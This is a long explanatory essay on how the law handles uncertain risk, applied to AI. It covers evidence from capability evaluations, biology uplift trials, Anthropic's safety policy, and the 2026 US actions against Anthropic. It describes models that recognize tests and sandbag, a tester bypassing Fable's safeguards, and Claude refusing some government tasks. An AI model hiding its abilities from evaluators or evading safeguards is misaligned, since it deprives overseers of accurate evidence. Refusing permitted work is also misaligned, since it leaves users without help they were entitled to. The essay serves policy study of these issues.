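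Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court was stricter with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Benzene, an industrial chemical, was known to cause leukemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about low ones. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and cut the exposure limit from ten parts per million to one, which it considered the lowest feasible level.

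In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene by five votes to four. OSHA's statute defined a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment. Justice Stevens, in the lead opinion, read this to mean that OSHA must first find that workers face a significant risk under the existing limit. OSHA had to show that such a risk more likely than not existed, and a general assumption about carcinogens was not enough.

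This is less strict than it sounds, because the agency has to prove the risk, not the harm. It could show, for example, that workers more likely than not face a one-in-a-thousand chance of fatal cancer, which Stevens suggested a reasonable person might well consider significant. He also let OSHA use cautious assumptions to interpret the data, as long as reputable scientists supported them. That seems more generous than the lobster ruling, though OSHA still needed evidence to which it could apply those assumptions.

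OSHA then estimated the risk and, based on that estimate, set the limit at one part per million again in 1987. The ruling had delayed the stricter limit by seven years.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

European courts start from the EU treaty, which states that environmental policy is to be based on the precautionary principle. Judges have extended the principle to public health. The main case on what it requires is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Scientists had not established whether this happened or how often.

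The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the Council could not overrule its experts on the basis of a theory. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, and need not wait until people fall ill.

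Under the court's conditions, the authorities cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk or require a company to prove zero risk, which nobody could do. Before acting, they must carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If they depart from their committee's advice, they need reasons of comparable scientific weight, much as Judge Zilly required in the owl case. The court checks for "manifest error", meaning an obvious mistake, and for abuse of power, but does not decide which scientists are right.

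The European judges also treated the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. Unlike the American wildlife services, the authorities may make that choice openly once scientists have described the danger.

The Council would have had a good chance of winning under *Ethyl*, but very little chance under the word "likely". Its own experts did not think the danger had been shown, and it probably could not have claimed that serious harm was more probable than not.

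### The words of the statute

What an agency may do under uncertainty therefore depends mainly on the wording of the law it applies. A law that uses the word "likely" requires a best estimate, which the agency may base on imperfect models but not on a presumption. A law about endangerment lets the agency act on a smaller chance of harm when the harm would be greater.

A statute's wording does not fully determine how courts will rule. *Ethyl* and the Benzene case were each decided by a single vote, and the dissenters in the Benzene case thought that Stevens had invented the requirement of a significant risk. Judges can also read the same record more or less generously, as the two seal rulings show. But a legislature can amend the statute to reverse a court's reading or to preserve it. In 1977 Congress wrote the result of *Ethyl* into the Clean Air Act by replacing "will endanger" with language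 covering pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health.

With the burden of proof on the agency, the evenly split staff in the invented AI case could not restrict the model under a statute about "likely" attackers, no matter how much damage an attack would do, but they probably could under the 1977 wording.

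## What can capability evaluations prove?

Whichever wording a legislature chooses, an agency has to use a test score to reach a finding about danger. In the invented case, the model took over three of ten networks. To restrict it under a law about harm, the agency has to infer that the model can take over networks like these in general, that real attackers could use this ability against real targets, and that enough of them would do so, with bad enough results. A law that sets a capability threshold requires only the first inference, which is a large part of its appeal.

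Different claims about a model's danger need different kinds of evidence. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring, mostly support claims about ability. So does expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who don't, so they are the best evidence on whether it would help an attacker. Incidents show what a model has done outside a test. Nobody can run an experiment on expected harm, so officials have to rely on forecasts.

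### Twelve out of forty

Suppose a law sets the threshold at 25 percent of some class of hacking tasks, and a model solves 12 of the 40 tasks in the test. Its score of 30 percent is above the threshold, but the 40 tasks are only a sample, and another 40 would probably have given a different score.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. A common formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, is (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. For 12 out of 40, it gives about 18 to 45 percent. The 25 percent threshold lies inside that range, so the result does not establish whether the model's true rate is above or below it. A model with a true rate of 25 percent would solve 12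 or more of the tasks about 28 percent of the time. For three networks out of ten, the interval is about 11 to 60 percent.

A test result may meet a legal standard of proof without being statistically significant. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is now about a 79 percent chance that the model's true rate is above 25 percent, which satisfies the preponderance standard. An agency that dismissed the score as statistically insignificant would be demanding more certainty than that standard requires, much as the acting director did when he asked for conclusive evidence about the lynx.

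At the same success rate, the agency would need about 290 tasks before the whole interval rose above 25 percent. Realistic simulated networks take work to build, so it will probably never have that many. It could instead start the duties at a lower score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty. With a threshold of 15 percent, 12 out of 40 would be conclusive, but the law would also catch some models that don't have the worrying level of ability. It is also hard to say how big the margin should be. Anthropic once used a fixed one but dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support it, according to the changelog in its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

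### Sixty failures

Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts to break into a system and fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail 60 times in a row with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 5 percent but not lower ones, so they can't conclude that the model is unable to break in. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 straight failures.

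If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, an attacker who could run it 50 times would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

This also depends on the attempts being independent. If all 60 failed because of the same missing tool or the same bug in the test, they count as closer to one failure than to 60.

### Once or every time?

The success rate on a single try can hide large differences between models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

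If a model gets a question right in five of the six runs, its single-try score on that question is 83 percent. Any four of those runs will include at least one correct answer, but four drawn at random have only a one-in-three chance of all being correct. Kelly and colleagues applied the same idea to whole groups, taking four runs of each of the four variants.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 runs | Right in all 16 runs |
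|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The best and worst models score almost the same when judged by whether they can ever get a group's questions right, but 74 points apart when judged by whether they always do. The gap between the columns is the useful part. The scores themselves are not estimates of anything dangerous, because the questions are harmless and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong during development.

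The "at least once" column matters more for judging danger when an attacker can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. Hacking often meets both conditions, although failed attempts may alert defenders. Consistency matters more when each attempt is slow or expensive, or when the user can't recognize a wrong answer. A beginner who gets four different laboratory protocols from a model may not know which one to follow.

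Success on a long task depends on how reliably a model completes each step and whether it can catch and retry the steps it fails. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time will finish all ten only 35 percent of the time. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, it will finish all ten 99 percent of the time. A developer that argues its model is too unreliable to be dangerous therefore has to show that attackers couldn't try again.

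The study also bears on the problem of independence. On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Repeating one task 60 times gives good evidence about that task but much weaker evidence about other tasks, so an evaluator who reports 60 failures should say how many different tasks they cover.

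### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model takes over a network in a properly run test, it can take over that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. A failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when the test is more likely to detect it.

Elicitation can greatly change a model's score. In tests by Kelly and colleagues where only the reasoning setting changed, Gemini 3.6 Flash was right in all 16 runs for 8 percent of the groups when it answered without reasoning, and for 44.7 percent when it reasoned at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3 percent at low effort to 67.6 percent at its highest.

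Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6 percent of runs, and this alone lowered its "all 16" score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. Counting refusals as failures makes sense in a test of reliability, but it is a mistake in a test of dangerous ability, because the model may know the answer and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

Companies with every reason to test carefully have fallen short here. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low (the admission appears in the change log for its safety framework; Anthropic 2026). In the new version of its policy that month, it told testers to match the effort they expected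 from potential adversaries. That is the right standard, but an outsider can hardly tell whether testers have met it.

In the invented case, the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The developer's test, in which the model never got past the first machine, may be accurate about the model without hacking tools, but the agency's three break-ins are better evidence of what the model can do. The developer objects that no customer would get those tools, but whether that matters depends on whether attackers could get or build something similar.

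Successes can mislead too. The task may be easier than its real-world equivalent, for example because nobody is defending the network, or the model may have seen the answers during training. Human results can be compromised in a similar way. In one study described below, a few volunteers found some of the test questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using one of the question sets early.

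### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, and it may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can recognize a test and still perform as well as it can, so evidence of recognition is not by itself evidence of sandbagging.

Anthropic warns in the July 2026 version of its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts apply very high evidentiary standards and consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect. Anthropic also wants outside reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead.

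More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a model lacks some ability, a 40 percent chance that it has the ability and will show it, and a 10 percent chance that it has the ability and will hide it. The model then fails 60 tests that it would often have passed if it had the ability and was trying. This practically rules out the possibility that it has the ability and will show it. The chance that the model has the ability falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent, but more failures won't lower it further. Officials would need another kind of evidence, for example from training the model further on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it was hiding.

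The same arithmetic is also a reason not to overreact, since sixty failures raised the chance of concealment from 10 to 17 percent, which is still unlikely. An agency that wanted to restrict the model on this ground would need some independent evidence that the model behaves differently in tests. Even with that evidence, a restriction would be hard to justify under a law that required danger to be "likely".

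### Would it help an attacker?

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that benchmarks used to be a good way of ruling out biological danger, because models did worse than experts on them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score shows that the model can answer hard questions about laboratory work, but not that a beginner with the model could do the work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark that OpenAI has since built, with 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. This benchmark is somewhat closer to laboratory work, but it still doesn't test what a beginner could do with the model.

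Red-teaming more closely resembles what an attacker would do. In an early exercise by RAND, a research organization, 15 teams planned simulated biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a 2023 language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe that exercise in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They argue that red-teaming is good at showing that a dangerous ability exists, but can't show on its own whether a model systematically gives non-experts "uplift", meaning an improvement over what the same people could do with public tools.

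Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights combined expert judgment with control groups in their own study. Participants with limited scientific training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third worked without the model on the first day and with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers had set the criteria for "material" uplift in advance. The experts rated some of the model's instructions as equal to an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which suggests that a model can explain something very well without being much more useful than a search engine.

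### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work took place in summer 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

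Only four people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI finished the core sequence of three tasks, against five (6.6 percent) in the group without it. With so few finishers, the trial could hardly have detected a modest effect on the main outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

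Newspapers could fairly report that AI made no significant difference in the trial. An agency applying a preponderance standard would instead find that AI helps, because the pooled analysis put the probability of that at about 85 percent. The agency would have more trouble deciding whether a 1.4-fold improvement is enough to matter, since a statute that refers only to "assistance" doesn't specify how much is required.

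Trials using computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

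*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing figures for how much AI helps with thinking and with laboratory work. The studies measured different things in different people, so a fourfold difference between their results doesn't show that AI helps four times as much with thinking. The review recommends separate measurements for gathering information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from mistakes.

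Trials of people also have an elicitation problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. A determined attacker might learn to do so. According to METR, 40 percent of the participants with AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models troubleshoot the experiments.

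### How long a trial stays true

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests against them. It adds that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

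The result of the laboratory trial is already dated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. This suggested that the obstacle was manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, not 21 percent. Wrong advice from the models explains part of the poor overall result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and expect that newer trials could find more uplift.

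An agency in 2026 could still cite the trial as the best available evidence. But it would have to explain why a finding about mid-2025 models applies to the model it is assessing, and the reanalysis makes that difficult.

Small trials are quicker but can show very little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which ten people used a new model, Beam, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. The developers acknowledge that the study was not statistically significant and had a large outlier, yet they conclude that neither model gives beginners material help. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because every participant had an AI model. The plans may all have been poor, which would be some reassurance, but the study needed a group without AI to measure uplift.

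Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents avoid most of these problems. But one incident doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, or whether someone with less skill and computing power than OpenAI could direct it. Evidence from an incident also arrives too late for an agency that is supposed to act before harm occurs. A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe if few people have used it.

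### From uplift to harm

To estimate expected harm from uplift, the agency needs to know who would use the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone attackers mainly gain information and still struggle with the physical work, while organized groups can pool their skills to put the information into practice. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with more, but a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more.

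Suppose 20 groups a year attempt some attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000. The annual chance of a successful attack rises from about 0.2 percent to about 1 percent. With 200 groups, it rises from about 2 percent to about 10 percent. The number of groups matters as much as the uplift, and no test of the model can reveal that number.

The best available substitute is probably to ask forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports what they would expect if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI made people five times as successful. They associated that finding with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, perhaps because laboratory skill is just one of the obstacles. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but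 the forecasters' estimates did move much closer together after they saw the trial's actual results and each other's forecasts.

### When a company cannot rule it out

Companies have had to decide what to do with inconclusive results sooner than governments have. Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. The company's weapons threshold, as quoted in its report on the decision, was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

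The new model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the relevant tests. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards. It later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help such people. The safeguards included filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights.

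Anthropic had taken on the burden of proving that the model was below the threshold, so it had to apply safeguards when the evidence was inconclusive. This requirement was bearable because Anthropic could still sell the model. It could also remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The rule worked less well as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. In a post explaining why, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that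 the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it had supported also gave ambiguous results.

In that situation, a rule that classifies a model as dangerous whenever danger cannot be ruled out covers almost every new top model, while a rule that requires proof of danger covers almost none. The tests no longer distinguish much between models, so the classification depends almost entirely on the burden of proof. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

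The new policy no longer tries to name in advance the tests that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. A very capable model can therefore pass if its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against these weapons, and expects to meet its own recommendation.

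Anthropic no longer promises to meet all of its recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. Its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. It now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though it says it remains free to pause in others. It argues that if only careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

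Requiring a "strong argument" is more sensible than requiring a pass mark on a test that everyone passes, but it is also much vaguer. Anthropic concedes that people may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties judge the arguments, probably under government regulation, but they would need a standard of proof, which the policy does not supply.

### What the evaluator should disclose

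Outsiders can judge an argument about a model only if they know how the testers got their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, which the researchers drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

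| Subject | What the evaluator should disclose | What a reader otherwise cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability and type of attacker in question, a sample task, and the scores that would rule the danger in or out | Whether the evaluator chose those scores after seeing the results |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of tasks, and who or what graded the answers | How wide the margin of error is, and whether another grader would agree |
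| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during testing and the techniques used | Whether a low score reflects weak effort or refusals |
| Performance | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Whether one lucky or unlucky run produced the score |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no such comparison | What "better than an expert" means |
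| Interpretation | The conclusions, what would disprove them, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and notable disagreements | Whether the staff had time to think, and whether any of them dissented |

For a legal finding, the most valuable requirement is probably that evaluators state which scores would count as evidence and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 percent on an easy multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for it and would call for more testing. A model that fails an easy test despite good elicitation is unlikely to manage the real task, but passing the test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

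The last row would also have been useful in species cases such as the owl's.

STREAM measures how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the report describes it honestly. Even so, the standard seems hard to meet. Gupta and colleagues note that when STREAM's designers assessed model reports, none satisfied it.

The standard allows an evaluator to leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The NSA could do something similar with its classified cyber tests, but Executive Order 14409 does not require it to.

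## What evidence supported the US actions against Anthropic in 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models after a tester got around the safeguards on one of them. The department published no test results. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had excluded the company from its supply chain in a dispute over how much control a supplier may keep over its product. The dispute was not about a measured capability, but it led to two court rulings on technical claims about an AI model.

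### The June letter

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

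Commerce did this by imposing a license requirement. The export regulations let it privately inform a company by letter that a certain kind of export now needs a license, and the requirement applies at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often sent such letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been as broad as this one. It was also the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

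Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In it, Commerce cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That is an odd basis for a rule that also covered people outside those countries, such as a student in Canada. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

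The other provision is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The same section calls for an interagency process, involving the Defense, Energy and State departments, to identify that technology. The published accounts of the letter describe no interagency review of Fable or Mythos. If none took place, specialists in other departments had no formal chance to question the evidence.

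### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that a tester found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that the result was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. (The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.) According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

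Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It also said that the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

Both accounts could be partly true. Sacks described what someone could do with Fable after getting past the safeguards, while Anthropic mainly argued that this added little to what attackers could already do with other models. To settle the matter, officials would have needed the partner's full results, an independent attempt to repeat them, and the same test on competing models. The test on competing models probably matters most, because Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. If those models had the same weakness, the evidence did not justify restricting only Anthropic's.

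The government had a good reason not to publish the method, because attackers could have used it. But it published no general description of the threat either when it sent the letter. Just Security pointed out that this encouraged speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the speculation by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

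The restriction also fitted the alleged danger poorly. Export law applies only to foreigners, but an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could. Read literally, the order would have left Fable available to American criminals while shutting out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the bypass.

Anthropic did not object in principle to a government blocking a model. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to stop the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon litigation, thought the June order had a plausible legal framework but no standards and an unclear factual basis.

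Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Officials would have had reason to lift them whether Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw or the flaw had been minor all along, so the decision does not show which account was right.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if Sacks was right about the danger, Commerce had authority only over exports. Under its regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An Anthropic employee who handles a model's weights probably receives the technology, but an ordinary user only gets answers to questions sent over the internet, without seeing the weights or the source code.

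Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release. Commerce's best reply is probably that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly excludes finished programs.

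Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a cyber weapon. This theory would connect the legal basis more closely to the alleged danger, but it would require evidence about particular answers, whereas Commerce had restricted the models as a whole.

### Little for a court to review

A developer has few ways to dispute the evidence behind such a letter. The Export Control Reform Act exempts official actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review, so Anthropic could not have asked a court to decide whether the letter was arbitrary and capricious. Nor can a developer challenge an export control solely because officials entirely ignored an important part of the problem, which was the plainest fault in the seatbelt case.

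A company can still argue that Commerce had no legal power to act. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered such a claim from a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on a restricted list over alleged forced labor. The court held that the company had to show a violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it refused to suspend the listing. Under that test, Commerce could probably win with a debatable reading of "export", although a court applying the ordinary rules would decide for itself what the word means.

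A developer could still bring constitutional claims, arguing that officials punished it for its opinions or denied it a fair hearing. The technical evidence might then be indirectly relevant. If officials knew that competing models had the same flaw, that would help show that the flaw was not their real reason for acting. But the court would decide why the government acted and whether it acted fairly, not whether Fable was dangerous.

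Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the letter on June 23. It argued, among other things, that using a model over the internet does not release the model's technology. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The Pentagon's dispute with its supplier

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth argued that no vendor should have a veto over lawful military operations.

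On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label on social media. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

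The formal determinations followed on March 3, under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the statutes were separate legal authorities, and that it had to challenge the determinations in different courts.

### Two definitions of risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" the system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the term similarly but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and to "manipulate" instead of "subvert".

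Both definitions cover what someone "may" do, so the Pentagon could exclude a supplier without showing that interference was likely. However, it had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The 2018 act also requires notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay.

The standards of review were similar. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test to the 2010 designation. The 2018 act sends cases straight to the D.C. Circuit and lists its own grounds for overturning an action. Those grounds largely repeat the usual ones and add a requirement that the action have substantial support in the record.

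The Pentagon's main evidence in the California case was a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the military would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought a say in operational decisions, criticized the Pentagon in the press and questioned a military use of Claude.

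Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The table shows how differently the two courts treated largely the same facts.

| Fact | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had refused some government users' requests | The example in the Pentagon's briefs involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix it | Restrictions built into Claude had stopped government tasks more than once |
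| Anthropic's reported questions about the use of Claude in a military operation | An executive asked a question, nobody stopped the use, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed |
| Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term | This was an open bargaining position, not covert sabotage | This was the reason for the exclusion, and a lawful one |
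| Anthropic criticized the government in public | The criticism was a substantial motive for unlawful retaliation | The company's views on regulating AI were not the reason |
| The company could respond only afterwards | The government had shown no urgency that justified this | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough |

### The California ruling

Lin accepted that the government deserved deference on national security, but she found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of covert sabotage. She wrote that asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. The government argued that predicting supply-chain risks fell within its expertise, but she held that the designation failed even with maximum deference, because nobody had explained how an open disagreement about a contract would lead to sabotage.

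The Pentagon had also skipped steps that might have produced better evidence. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had had fuller information. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

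The timing of the evidence also counted against the Pentagon. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government argued that continued negotiations showed it was not punishing Anthropic for its speech. Lin thought they showed that officials did not really see the company as a saboteur.

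Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) explains that courts may look beyond the administrative record when there are signs of bad faith, though they are more hesitant to do so in national security cases. Lin admitted the March 4 email on that basis and said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

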